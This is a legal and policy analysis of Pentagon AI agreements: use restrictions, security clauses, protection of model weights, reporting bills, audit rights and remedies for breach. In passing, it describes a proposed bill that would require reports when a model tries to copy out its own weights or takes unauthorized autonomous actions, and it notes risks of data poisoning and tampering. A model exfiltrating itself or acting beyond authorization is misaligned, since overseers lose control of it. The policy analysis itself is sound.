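| Provision | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Use | It sets the range of permitted military tasks |
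| No intentional surveillance of US persons | Use | It restricts what military users may do |
| Facility and personnel clearances | Security | They limit who may see classified information |
| Authorization of the network | Security | Officials must accept the system's risks before it operates |
| Testing before a new model is deployed | Security | It may reveal tampering or dangerous faults |
| Cloud-only deployment | Both | It excludes use aboard weapons and keeps the model in controlled data centers |
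| Company-run safety stack | Both | It can block prohibited uses, but it also adds software that officials must secure |
| Cleared company engineers | Both | They may notice misuse, but they also see sensitive operations |

A company can satisfy one type of term and fail to agree on the other. Anthropic had its top secret facility clearance and level 5 authorization while the disputed restrictions were in force, and the Pentagon had not treated the restrictions as a security problem. OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" doesn't show how well it protects its own network.

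The Pentagon had an obvious reason to resist use terms, which mainly restrict it, and to ask for more security terms, which mainly put duties on the company. Yet neither OpenAI's account nor the California court's description of the Anthropic talks mentions a deadline for reporting breaches or a limit on reusing military data. Redacted or unreleased text may cover those subjects, but the public argument was not about them.

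Better security terms might have addressed part of the Pentagon's concern about Anthropic. If officials feared a sabotaged update, the agreement could have guaranteed them time to test each new model and the right to keep using the old one. Testing was already standard practice. Before using the power in section 3252, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin found no evidence from the government showing which measures it had considered. But such terms would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

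### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from more companies on its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, lists seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that develops open models. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so three of the four developers from 2025 took part, either directly or through a parent company.

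Counts of the companies vary. The Washington Examiner has six in its headline because it separately treats Google's deal, which had become public earlier that week. Its full list matches Martin's seven. A count of eight must either include a later signatory or count xAI separately from SpaceX, but the available accounts do not establish which.

The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, although the usual scale for cloud services ends at level 6. Martin says both are approved for information up to secret, while the Washington Examiner does not define level 7. Level 7 probably involves more sensitive information or stricter controls, since a separate level for exactly the same material would make little sense.

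The known terms again concern how the systems are used. The Pentagon said it would deploy them for "lawful operational use". Under its contract, Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to accept classified work. Google said it supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but a public statement is weaker than a contractual restriction.

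The Pentagon also said it wanted to avoid dependence on a single AI supplier. With seven companies available, it can replace one that rejects its terms more easily than it could replace Anthropic in February. This weakens each developer's bargaining position on permitted uses. Officials could also use their stronger position to insist on strict security.

Neither news account specifies whether these are other transaction agreements, and the answer may differ between companies:

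- **OpenAI:** its February classified deployment was a modification of an other transaction agreement, so the May agreement probably used the same one.
- **Google and SpaceX:** other transaction agreements are likely, because Google and xAI already had them, and The Intercept expects their classified-network documents from its lawsuit over those agreements.
- **Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection:** the legal form is unknown. They were not among the four companies with 2025 awards, and the Pentagon could have used new prototype agreements, ordinary contracts or changes to existing ones.

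USASpending.gov, the main public spending database, will not settle the question. Poulson, a journalist who tracks military technology contracts, points out that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure there. A missing entry could mean that the Pentagon used such an agreement or that no money had changed hands.

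## Do the agreements protect a developer's own models and networks?

They mostly do not. Even the full standard cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, protects only military information and the systems that hold it. An AI developer's most valuable property is the weights of its best models, the code that trained them, and the computers its researchers use to build the next ones. These are usually separate from the systems the clause covers.

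A December 2025 law directs the Pentagon to set security requirements that cover model weights, including under other transaction agreements. The law doesn't bind any company until the Pentagon acts, and there is little public evidence that the Pentagon has done so.

### Why ordinary weights are outside the standard clause

The clause covers only those company computers that handle covered defense information, as the Department of Defense defines that term. A developer with a $200 million agreement could therefore own a training cluster worth billions and have no duty under the clause to secure it.

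Storing a model's weights on a system would bring that system under the clause only if the weights were themselves covered defense information. If they were, it would most likely be as controlled technical information. The clause's examples of technical information include data sets, source code and executable code, so weights and training code would probably count. The link to the contract is also easy to show, because the developer uses its model to do the contracted work.

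The test on controls is the hard one to meet. The information must need protection under a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, and technical information must also have a military or space application. A company's wish to keep a trade secret is not enough. The weights of a general-purpose commercial model and the code that trained it would normally fail this test. Weights that a company has lawfully published without restrictions cannot be controlled technical information.

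### Three copies of one model

Suppose a developer has a contract or prototype agreement with the Army and keeps three copies of the same model:

- **The commercial copy** is on the company's main cluster, which serves paying customers and holds no Pentagon data.
- **The government-cloud copy** has identical weights and runs in a cloud environment that officials have authorized for controlled unclassified information. Soldiers use it there.
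- **The fine-tuned copy** is on separate servers that the company owns. Its engineers are training it on controlled maintenance manuals.

| Copy | With the standard clause | With a negotiated equivalent | With no clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | No duty | No duty under a term like DARPA's model article, unless the parties add one on weights | No duty under the agreement |
| Government-cloud | Government authorization, plus the standard cloud clause if the developer runs the service for the Pentagon | Government authorization, plus any duties in the agreement | Government authorization |
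| Fine-tuned | NIST SP 800-171 on the servers, and incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same, but the parties may change the standard or the deadline | No duty to meet NIST SP 800-171. Export law still limits access to the manuals, and a duty to report incidents is arguable |

The copy of the weights in the government cloud has the most dependable protection, because the cloud's authorization does not depend on what the developer negotiated. But the authorization is meant to protect military data, and the weights benefit only because they are in the same place. If another company operates the cloud under its own contract, that company has most of the security duties. On a secret network, the industrial security rules would apply instead of the standard clause, which covers only unclassified systems.

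Strict controls on the military's copy of a model protect soldiers' prompts and documents, but they don't make the weights much safer. The commercial copy is the same model as the one in the government cloud, so a thief could steal the weights from whichever place protects them least.

The commercial copy also matters to the Pentagon because the other two copies are made from it. An intruder who altered the weights on the commercial cluster could affect the model that military users receive without breaking into a government system, and testing before installation might not catch the change. A rule based on where the government's data is held would not cover this risk, because the tampering happens before any government data is present.

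### Do weights become controlled after training on controlled data?

The law is unsettled. The clause's definitions suggest two different arguments for treating the fine-tuned copy as covered defense information.

One argument is that if the fine-tuned model can reproduce a repair procedure from the manuals, anyone who has the weights effectively has the procedure. A rule that ignored this would let a company remove the protection from any document by training a model on it. But a model may learn only general patterns from a document without memorizing it, and it is hard to prove which has happened. Engineers can show that a model has memorized a passage by getting it to produce the passage, but failing to do so doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it.

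The other argument is that the model is a new technical product. The clause covers information that a company "developed" to perform the contract, so the weights might qualify even if nobody could recover a sentence of the manuals from them. They would still have to pass the test on controls, which for technical information is whether they would meet the Pentagon's criteria for a restricted distribution statement if distributed. A model built to help repair a fighter aircraft could plausibly meet the criteria, while one that answers questions about routine truck maintenance might not.

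It is therefore probably safest to treat weights fine-tuned on controlled manuals for a military customer as controlled. It is harder to decide which later models should also be controlled, because engineers might use the fine-tuned model's answers to train the next commercial model, or merge its improvements into the main weights. Controlling every later model could bring the developer's whole product line under the clause, and export law might stop some of its foreign researchers from working on it. But if no later model were controlled, a company could remove the control with one extra round of training.

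The parties can settle much of this in a prototype agreement. They could list the fine-tuned weights as protected information, require separate storage and forbid the company from merging them into commercial models. Some fine-tuning methods save the changes in a small separate file, which the company could protect without restricting the original model. But the agreement only covers the company's obligations to the Pentagon. If the weights contain export-controlled technical data, export law applies regardless of how the parties label them.

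### Must the developer report a theft of the commercial copy?

If foreign hackers copied the weights from the commercial cluster and reached no other system, the standard clause probably would not require the developer to tell the Pentagon, because that cluster holds no protected information.

The answer would change if the hackers also got into the servers with the manuals, perhaps through a login system that both clusters share. A "potentially adverse effect" on those servers would be enough. The answer would probably also change if the hackers altered the weights and the developer then installed the altered weights on a covered system.

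The Pentagon might argue that the theft by itself affects the government-cloud copy, because thieves with the weights on their own computers could search for inputs that make the model fail and later use them against soldiers. That danger is real, but the argument fits the clause's wording poorly. The clause requires an effect on the covered system or the information in it, and the theft changes nothing on that system.

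The clause covers only incidents that involve a computer network, so it might not cover an employee's theft of the weights on a drive, even if the weights were controlled. The broader definition in DARPA's model article would cover such a theft of controlled weights, but not of the commercial copy.

A negotiated agreement could require the developer to report the theft of any version of a model that the Pentagon uses. Without such a term, the reporting duty most likely to apply comes from the industrial security rules, which require a cleared company to tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its locations. A developer with no clearance would not have that duty, so the Pentagon could keep using a model for months without knowing that an adversary had a copy.

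### What section 1513 requires

Congress addressed model weights directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, and then to make suppliers follow it.

The framework has to cover, among other things:

- insider threats and security training
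- supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns)
- tampering with AI systems
- the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The requirements must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, and must give priority to the most capable AI systems. The strictest tier must give the systems most likely to attract skilled attackers protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government's own systems for purposes such as intelligence and military command.

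Section 1513 is much broader than the standard clause. It covers an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. These include source code, model weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and software for evaluating the system. In the three-copy example, the section would probably cover the commercial copy, because the developer made the military versions from it. A thief might most want an unreleased model that the Pentagon has not acquired, but the law probably would not cover that model until the developer used it to build something for the department.

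The law clearly covers prototype agreements. It defines a covered entity as one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under "a contract or other agreement" with the department, which includes cloud companies as well as developers. Congress told the Secretary to amend the defense supplement "or take other similar action", but an amended supplement would bind only companies with procurement contracts. To apply the requirements to prototype agreements, the Pentagon would need to do something more, such as change its regulation on those agreements or issue an instruction to agreements officers.

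Commentators have described the measure mainly in procurement terms. Lawfare, a national security law site, expects the standards to become requirements in "all relevant procurement contracts". The definition of a covered entity is broader than that, so the Pentagon would not fully implement the law if it changed only the supplement. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls the provision "an important first". ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, describes it in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* as closing a dangerous gap and setting baseline protections against model theft and poisoned training data. That is a fair account of the aim, but the Pentagon still had to write those protections.

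Congress set no deadline for the framework or for the requirements on suppliers. The section's only dated requirement is a progress update to the congressional defense committees by June 16, 2026, which the Pentagon need not publish. The standard security clauses still did not mention model weights after the Pentagon reissued its instructions for them in July, and the department's regulatory priorities for fiscal 2026 do not include a rule on AI security. Officials may be working on the framework privately, but a developer negotiating a prototype agreement in late 2026 would find no new standard clause on weights.

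The suspension of CMMC's second phase makes the task harder because Congress wanted the framework to extend existing programs where feasible, and named CMMC as one of them. The Pentagon could still write strict requirements for AI developers, but for now it would have to build them on a program that relies mainly on self-assessment.

Section 1513 also requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security measures against how much they would slow AI development. Developers could use this to argue for lighter rules. Their case is reasonable where a measure would stop researchers from doing ordinary work, but weaker against a requirement to report thefts, which demands little of them until a theft occurs.

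### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress may add reporting duties before the Pentagon finishes the framework. The fiscal 2027 authorization bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but it was not yet law in early December.

Section 1634 of the committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors. Its title and subject closely match those of a separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, which Vincent (2026) describes in detail in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* also connects Banks's proposal to the authorization bill and reports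 his concern about Chinese nationals working at American AI companies.

Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the Pentagon would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to:

- describe their security measures and disclose who has access to model weights and training
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
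- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

The $100 million threshold might not cover the four developers with 2025 agreements, depending on what "worth" means. All four would exceed it if "worth" refers to the $200 million ceiling of each agreement. If it refers to money committed, the initial $2 million or so for each would fall far short, though other deals might count. The final text would need to define "worth" and explicitly include other transaction agreements.

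Gillibrand had introduced a broader Senate bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would require a reporting clause in every contract "or other agreement" under which a company supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model, meaning one that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. The clause would cover incidents involving any AI model that the company develops, trains, hosts or provides. The company would therefore have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if the commercial copy or an unreleased model were stolen.

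That bill also covers some incidents in which a model acts on its own. A company would have 72 hours to report a model that tried to copy out weights, and seven days to report other unauthorized autonomous actions that posed a significant risk to national security or to the department. The Pentagon would have to add the clause to existing agreements within 90 days of enactment, although changing a signed prototype agreement normally requires the company's consent.

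The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed amendment, takes a much lighter approach. It would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity, but companies would not have to follow it. Another amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and for a study of whether the Pentagon should lead its own secure project to build artificial general intelligence.

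The table compares how these measures would treat the stolen commercial copy.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach prototype agreements? | Must the company report the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | In force | Only if the parties include it or an equivalent | Usually not |
| Section 1513 | Law, but the Pentagon must set the requirements | Yes, though amending the supplement alone would not be enough | Depends on the requirements |
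| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Probably, if the deal is large enough | Probably, within 72 hours |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours |
| House amendment on voluntary guidance | Proposed | Unclear | No |

Reporting rules would require companies to tell the Pentagon about a theft but would not prevent one. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would probably improve security indirectly, since a company that has to list everyone with access to its weights may find that too many people have it. But the Pentagon would still need section 1513 or a negotiated term to require better protection.

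### How strong should the protection be?

Researchers usually rate the security of a model's weights by the attackers it could stop. RAND, a US research organization, introduced the common five-level scale in a 2024 report. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, explains that level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights.

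Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe Level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, whose expertise may be years ahead of public knowledge. They argue that AI data centers need their own standard, one that developers can update and that limits lost productivity.

NIST SP 800-171 has a different purpose, which is to protect controlled unclassified information. Its 110 requirements are the same for a small parts manufacturer and an AI developer if both hold such information. They would make an intrusion harder, but they shouldn't be relied on alone to stop a determined intelligence service. Even if the Pentagon extended the standard clause to every computer a developer owns, the weights would probably remain vulnerable to the attackers that worry Congress most. The top tier in section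 1513 is closer to what the researchers want, although Congress defined it by comparison with government systems rather than by the attackers it must stop.

Where a company keeps its weights matters as much as which standard it follows. The FAR.AI speaker notes that researchers sometimes still have weights on their own hardware and laptops, and expects developers to increasingly restrict weights to data centers. The standard clause would not require this for commercial weights. Military work can put weights in more places, because each new government environment may need its own copy, which another group of administrators could access. A copy in a well-protected government cloud still adds some risk, though less than one on a laptop.

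A developer's research methods are harder to protect than its weights. In a later report, RAND extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A rival that learned them might train a comparable model without stealing any weights. Section 1513 covers details of the methods behind a system the Pentagon acquires, but a security standard for computers would do little to stop employees from taking what they remember to another company.

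A developer might rationally spend less on security than the government would like. It would mainly consider its own losses from a theft, but the theft would also harm the country militarily if a hostile state gained the model. Developers could argue that the Pentagon need not interfere because they have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights. A customer that has committed $2 million is also in a poor position to demand a data center that can withstand a foreign intelligence service.

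The government could pay for part of the protection instead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill includes a section on prototyping secure AI data centers, a project that seems well suited to a prototype agreement.

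## Who checks compliance, and what follows a breach?

For unclassified work, the company mostly checks its own compliance. Pentagon inspectors can examine a developer's own servers only if the agreement allows it, but they review cleared facilities and authorized systems regardless of its terms. Officials usually need a clause in the agreement to withhold a payment or end the agreement, but they can withdraw a clearance or refuse a production award without one.

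### From self-assessment to inspection

The developer that copied the Army's controlled maintenance manuals to its own servers did so under an agreement that requires NIST SP 800-171. Its own staff would normally be the first to check those servers against the standard's 110 requirements. The Pentagon's scoring method converts the result into a score with a maximum of 110. The CMMC rules can require an ordinary contractor to record the result, but under a prototype agreement the Army would see a score only if an official had asked for one.

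The government needs a separate term in the agreement to inspect a developer's systems. Clause 252.240-7997 gives government assessors access to an ordinary contractor's systems, and an agreements officer can copy it into the agreement. If the officer cites only NIST SP 800-171, the developer must meet the standard but could refuse an inspection. The Army could then stop sending manuals, but it still wouldn't know how well the developer was protecting the ones it had already sent.

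The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews companies cleared for classified work, whatever their agreements say. These companies must also inspect their own security programs every year and certify that they have done so. The agency's reviews concentrate on classified information, so a developer could pass one while keeping unclassified Army manuals on a badly protected server.

An authorizing official keeps some control after approving a system, because the company must report changes and the official can withdraw approval if the risk becomes unacceptable. This oversight does not cover the company's other systems.

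### GAO's right to see records

Congress gave its own auditors a separate right of access in section 4022(c) of title 10 of the U.S. Code. A prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally include a clause that lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of any party and of any other organization that takes part in the work.

The statute does not limit GAO to financial records, so GAO could apparently ask for a developer's security assessments or a list of the employees who can open the Army's manuals. But GAO chooses whether to look, and it can only report what it finds, not fine a company or order it to fix a server.

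The right also has four limits:

- The requirement does not apply to a company that had no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year. The statute applies this test separately to each party, each other participant and their subordinate units.
- Some companies' only government agreements in that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions for research or prototypes. GAO may see only the types of record that those agreements already opened to the government.
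- The head of the contracting activity can waive the requirement if applying it would not be in the public interest. The waiver counts only if that official sends Congress and the Comptroller General the reasons before the agreement begins.
- GAO's access ends three years after the government's final payment. If OpenAI received its last payment in June 2027, when its agreement is due to end, GAO could examine its records until June 2030.

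### Could the exception cover an AI developer?

It could, depending on which company signed the agreement and what else that company had signed.

Whether the four 2025 agreements need the access clause depends on how the $5 million threshold is measured, because each has a ceiling far above $5 million but started with less than $2 million. An agreement that "provides for" payments up to its ceiling needs the clause. If it provides for only the initial amount and leaves the rest to later modifications, a company could argue that it falls below the threshold. The ceiling seems the better measure, since it is the amount both sides had in view when they signed.

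Determining whether the exception applies then requires a list of the company's other agreements. For OpenAI, whose agreement began on June 16, 2025, the relevant year started in June 2024. A single federal contract with an ordinary audit clause could be enough to rule out the exception. But OpenAI signed through OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and xAI almost certainly through AIQ Phase LLC. If either subsidiary had no earlier government business, it might qualify for the exception even if its parent would not. GAO might still be able to examine the parent's records if the parent took part in the work and had an audited agreement of its own.

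The exception depends on agreements "in the year prior" to the new one, and the wording leaves unclear whether older contracts count. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), lists Google among four companies that won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in 2022. If "in the year prior" refers to the signing date, that contract is too old to count. If it refers to when the government had audit access, the contract counts for as long as it gave that access. The statute's next paragraph uses "entered into" with the same one-year period, which favors the signing date. Google may well have signed other agreements in the relevant year that would settle the matter.

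### Remedies for a broken term

A company can break a security term without being hacked, for example by failing to install required controls on its servers. The table shows how the Pentagon could respond.

| Remedy | Does it depend on the agreement's text? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a milestone payment | Yes | Security must be part of the milestone or a condition of payment |
| End the agreement | Mostly | The text sets the grounds, the notice period and what the government still owes |
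| Sue for breach of the agreement | Yes | The harm from weak security is hard to price |
| Refuse a follow-on production award | No | Officials may want the product anyway |
| Suspend or withdraw a facility clearance | No | It affects only classified work |
| Withdraw a system's authorization | No | It also cuts off the system's military users |
| Pursue a false claim | Partly | The company must have knowingly made or caused a false claim for payment |

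Prototype agreements often pay a fixed sum when the company reaches a milestone, such as a working demonstration. If the milestone mentions only the demonstration, the Army would probably have to pay its developer even if the successful demonstration used data from an insecure server. An agreements officer can prevent this by making proof of compliance part of an early milestone.

**Termination.** If an ordinary procurement contract lacks a termination clause, the Christian doctrine would supply one, since Sheffield's *Other Transactions Authority* describes the doctrine as covering every applicable clause of the acquisition regulation. Officials cannot count on the doctrine for a prototype agreement, so they should make sure the agreement itself includes a termination article.

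A company that objected would also face unsettled law. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements. The Tucker Act, which allows certain money claims against the federal government, does apply, according to ACC (2025), a presentation from the Association of Corporate Counsel. Arnold & Porter's *Other Transactions Authority (OTA)* (2018) found very little precedent on claims under these agreements. That makes it hard to predict how a court would treat a loose term, such as the duty in NioCorp's agreement to meet NIST SP 800-171 "as soon as practical".

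Officials can decline to award production work for any lawful reason, including poor security. The statute does not make security a condition of a successful prototype, but the parties can make it one in the agreement.

How much a company fears losing the follow-on award depends on the program. GAO reviewed 18 weapon programs that used prototype agreements and found that only two planned to use the follow-on power. Ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for further development and then production, two planned to deliver through prototype agreements alone, and four were undecided. One of the two programs planning to use the power was a Space Force software project, whose officials thought the power suited software better than hardware. If they are right, losing the award would matter more to an AI developer than these numbers suggest.

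Withdrawing clearance or authorization is the strongest remedy because it can stop the work at once, but it is blunt. If an official withdrew a model's authorization, everyone using that system would lose the model. Having several suppliers makes that loss easier for the Pentagon to bear.

### False claims about cybersecurity

ACC lists the False Claims Act among the laws that apply to other transactions. The act punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A company can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. Private individuals, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery.

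The parties cannot agree to waive the act, but the terms of their agreement strongly affect what would count as a false claim. A developer that certified compliance with NIST SP 800-171 to get paid, knowing that its servers fell short, would be at serious risk of liability. If the agreement had no security term and the developer had never described its security to the government, prosecutors would have little basis for a case from weak server security alone.

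Recent cases show how much depends on such statements. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) describes several settlements that year, most of them with defense contractors. Two involved self-assessment scores:

- The Justice Department alleged that the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 although it knew it had not met enough requirements to earn it, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.
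- Georgia Tech allegedly reported a score of 98 for its whole campus, although it had no campus-wide IT system. The law firm Constantine Cannon summarizes the allegation that the score described a "fictitious" environment and was a condition of the Pentagon's awards. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000, according to D'Agostino, in *DOJ Cyber Fraud Settlements Show the Expanding Reach*.

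Hogan Lovells reports that in its July 2025 settlement with the biotechnology company Illumina, the Justice Department took the position that it does not need to show that anyone stole data. Payments can also be much larger than Georgia Tech's. Alston & Bird reports that the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net paid $11,253,400 over allegations, which they denied, that they had failed to follow another federal security standard.

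If an agreements officer doesn't ask for a score or a certification, the Pentagon therefore loses both a check on the company and the statement most likely to support a later false-claims case.

No false-claims case over cybersecurity under an other transaction agreement appears to be public, although a settlement announcement may not specify the kind of agreement. The nearest comparison is a suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. In July 2020, the Pentagon agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the company first obtained authorization or approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

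The deal was probably an other transaction. It combined a base agreement with a separate project agreement, as consortium awards do. GAO found that one consortium manager passed nearly all of $7.2 billion in pandemic agreements to five drug companies, which each received $450 million to $2 billion.

Brook Jackson worked for 18 days at Ventavia, a firm that ran three of the vaccine trial's sites. She alleged that the firm had falsified records and broken the trial's rules. The government declined to join her suit and later supported its dismissal. In March 2023, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Texas dismissed her false-claims counts (*United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, 2023). PacerMonitor (2024), a court-records service, lists an appeal filed that September.

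Payment to Pfizer depended on FDA authorization or approval, which the company obtained. An AI developer could similarly argue that the Army paid for a working demonstration and got one, so the security of the developer's servers did not affect what the Army owed. That argument would be much weaker if the agreement had made compliance with security requirements a condition of payment.

### What the inspector general found

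The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021) provides the most detailed official evidence on security under these agreements. The auditors examined 13 base agreements worth $24.6 billion and 57 projects under them. They read files, visited offices and interviewed staff between September 2019 and February 2021. They mostly chose the largest agreements, so the results do not give a failure rate for the whole department.

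Pentagon staff relied on consortium managers to decide which members could receive controlled or restricted information. In one Air Force competition, members needed an approved DD Form 2345 before they could see the attachments. The form certifies that a company is a qualified US contractor that may receive restricted data. The Air Force left the check to the manager and saw a company's form only when its proposal arrived, after the company already had the data. Of the five managing organizations sampled, only one vetted members' security when they joined.

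An Army case shows that officials may not follow a negotiated term even when its text is clear. The base agreement restricted projects to US contractors and required the agreements officer and a security office to approve foreign nationals. But the Army awarded a project to a company in New Zealand without either approval. The company also had no profile in the System for Award Management, the federal database officials use to check whether the government has excluded a company from awards. Violating national security protocols is one possible reason for exclusion.

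The auditors also found that officials usually reviewed each project's sensitivity separately, without considering what the documents revealed together. One manager posted all its project solicitations on a public website. The Navy had cleared them for release, but together they clearly showed the government's interests in areas such as trusted microelectronics. An AI developer that receives many unclassified briefings and test datasets could similarly piece together what the military can't yet do.

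The Pentagon agreed with 12 of the inspector general's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with the other. It revised its guide in July 2023, and SmallGovCon's *DoD Revises its Other Transactions Guide* reports that the new version generally requires consortium members that receive awards to register in the database. In March 2026, the DoD Inspector General still listed four recommendations as open. Two of them concern security, one on vetting members when they join and the other on reviewing solicitation documents as a whole.

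The audit is only indirect evidence about the AI agreements, which the Pentagon awarded directly to the companies, without a consortium. It also focused on how officials shared information before an award and did not test whether companies' servers met NIST SP 800-171.

### Gaps in the Pentagon's data

GAO's September 2025 report covers records rather than security, but officials need good records to supervise any agreement. The Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Of the 48 awards it listed as ordinary production contracts that had followed prototypes, only seven were ordinary production contracts. Officials attributed the errors to a field missing from their data collection form and have since restored the field.

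GAO also checked 2,431 records of consortium awards from fiscal years 2023 and 2024. In 395 of them, about 16 percent, the database named the consortium's manager instead of the company doing the work. Agreements officers usually have the right names in their own files, but after a serious breach at a supplier, an official could not rely on the central database to find all of the supplier's projects. The Pentagon agreed with both of the report's recommendations, which GAO still listed as open in January 2026.

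GAO's later report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at the Pentagon, through 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, such as which terms on data rights or testing had worked. An agreements officer who wrote a good limit on training with military data would therefore have no regular way to pass it on. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that it change its policy. The agreements with the four AI developers came too late for the detailed review, but GAO looked more briefly at prominent AI deals announced in fiscal 2025.

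### Pressure from Congress and outside critics

On July 6, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the full text of the Pentagon's agreements to put AI on its classified networks. She named eight companies, adding Oracle to the seven in earlier news accounts. She asked whether their terms were identical, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1. She also asked for any changes the two sides had proposed during negotiations.

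Warren had already written to Hegseth on March 23. She complained that by July the department had disclosed only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for answers by July 20, unclassified where possible. It is unclear whether the Pentagon replied. It does not have to answer a letter from one senator, but a congressional committee could issue a subpoena.

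Most of her questions concern surveillance, autonomous weapons and how the Pentagon tests models. None specifically covers breach reporting, model weights or the security of the companies' own networks. The full contracts would still answer many of those questions by showing which security terms each company had accepted.

Toh and Ayoub also criticize secrecy more broadly. They borrow legal scholar Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box", in which officials use hard-to-understand AI systems for national security work that the public cannot see. They argue that private ownership of the technology adds a third layer. Public databases contain basic facts about a purchase but rarely show whether a supplier breached its terms or what followed. Purchases through resellers can hide the original developer, and the government sometimes removes contracts from the databases.

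Their best evidence on security is an Army memo warning that a system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors was vulnerable to "insider threats, external attacks, and data spillage" because the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately. The case can support either side. The Army did find the weaknesses, but the public would not normally learn of a similar finding about an AI developer.

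Toh and Ayoub also object to industry leaders' wish for the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software testing. Prototype agreements already come close to allowing vendors to certify their own security when they set a standard without a right to inspect.

The authors accept that some information is too sensitive to publish, but they want the military to disclose basic details, such as how it uses AI systems, whether it has tested them adequately and what contractors do. The Pentagon has given few public reasons for withholding the terms of its AI agreements, beyond the military secrecy and corporate confidentiality that the government cited for its redactions.

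The Pentagon publishes security standards and reporting deadlines for ordinary contractors, so neither secrecy nor commercial confidentiality easily justifies hiding a line that names a standard or deadline in an AI developer's agreement. Secrecy is a good reason to hide what a model will do on a classified network, and a company's prices may well be confidential. There is also a better case for hiding a detailed description of a developer's defenses, since it could help an intruder.
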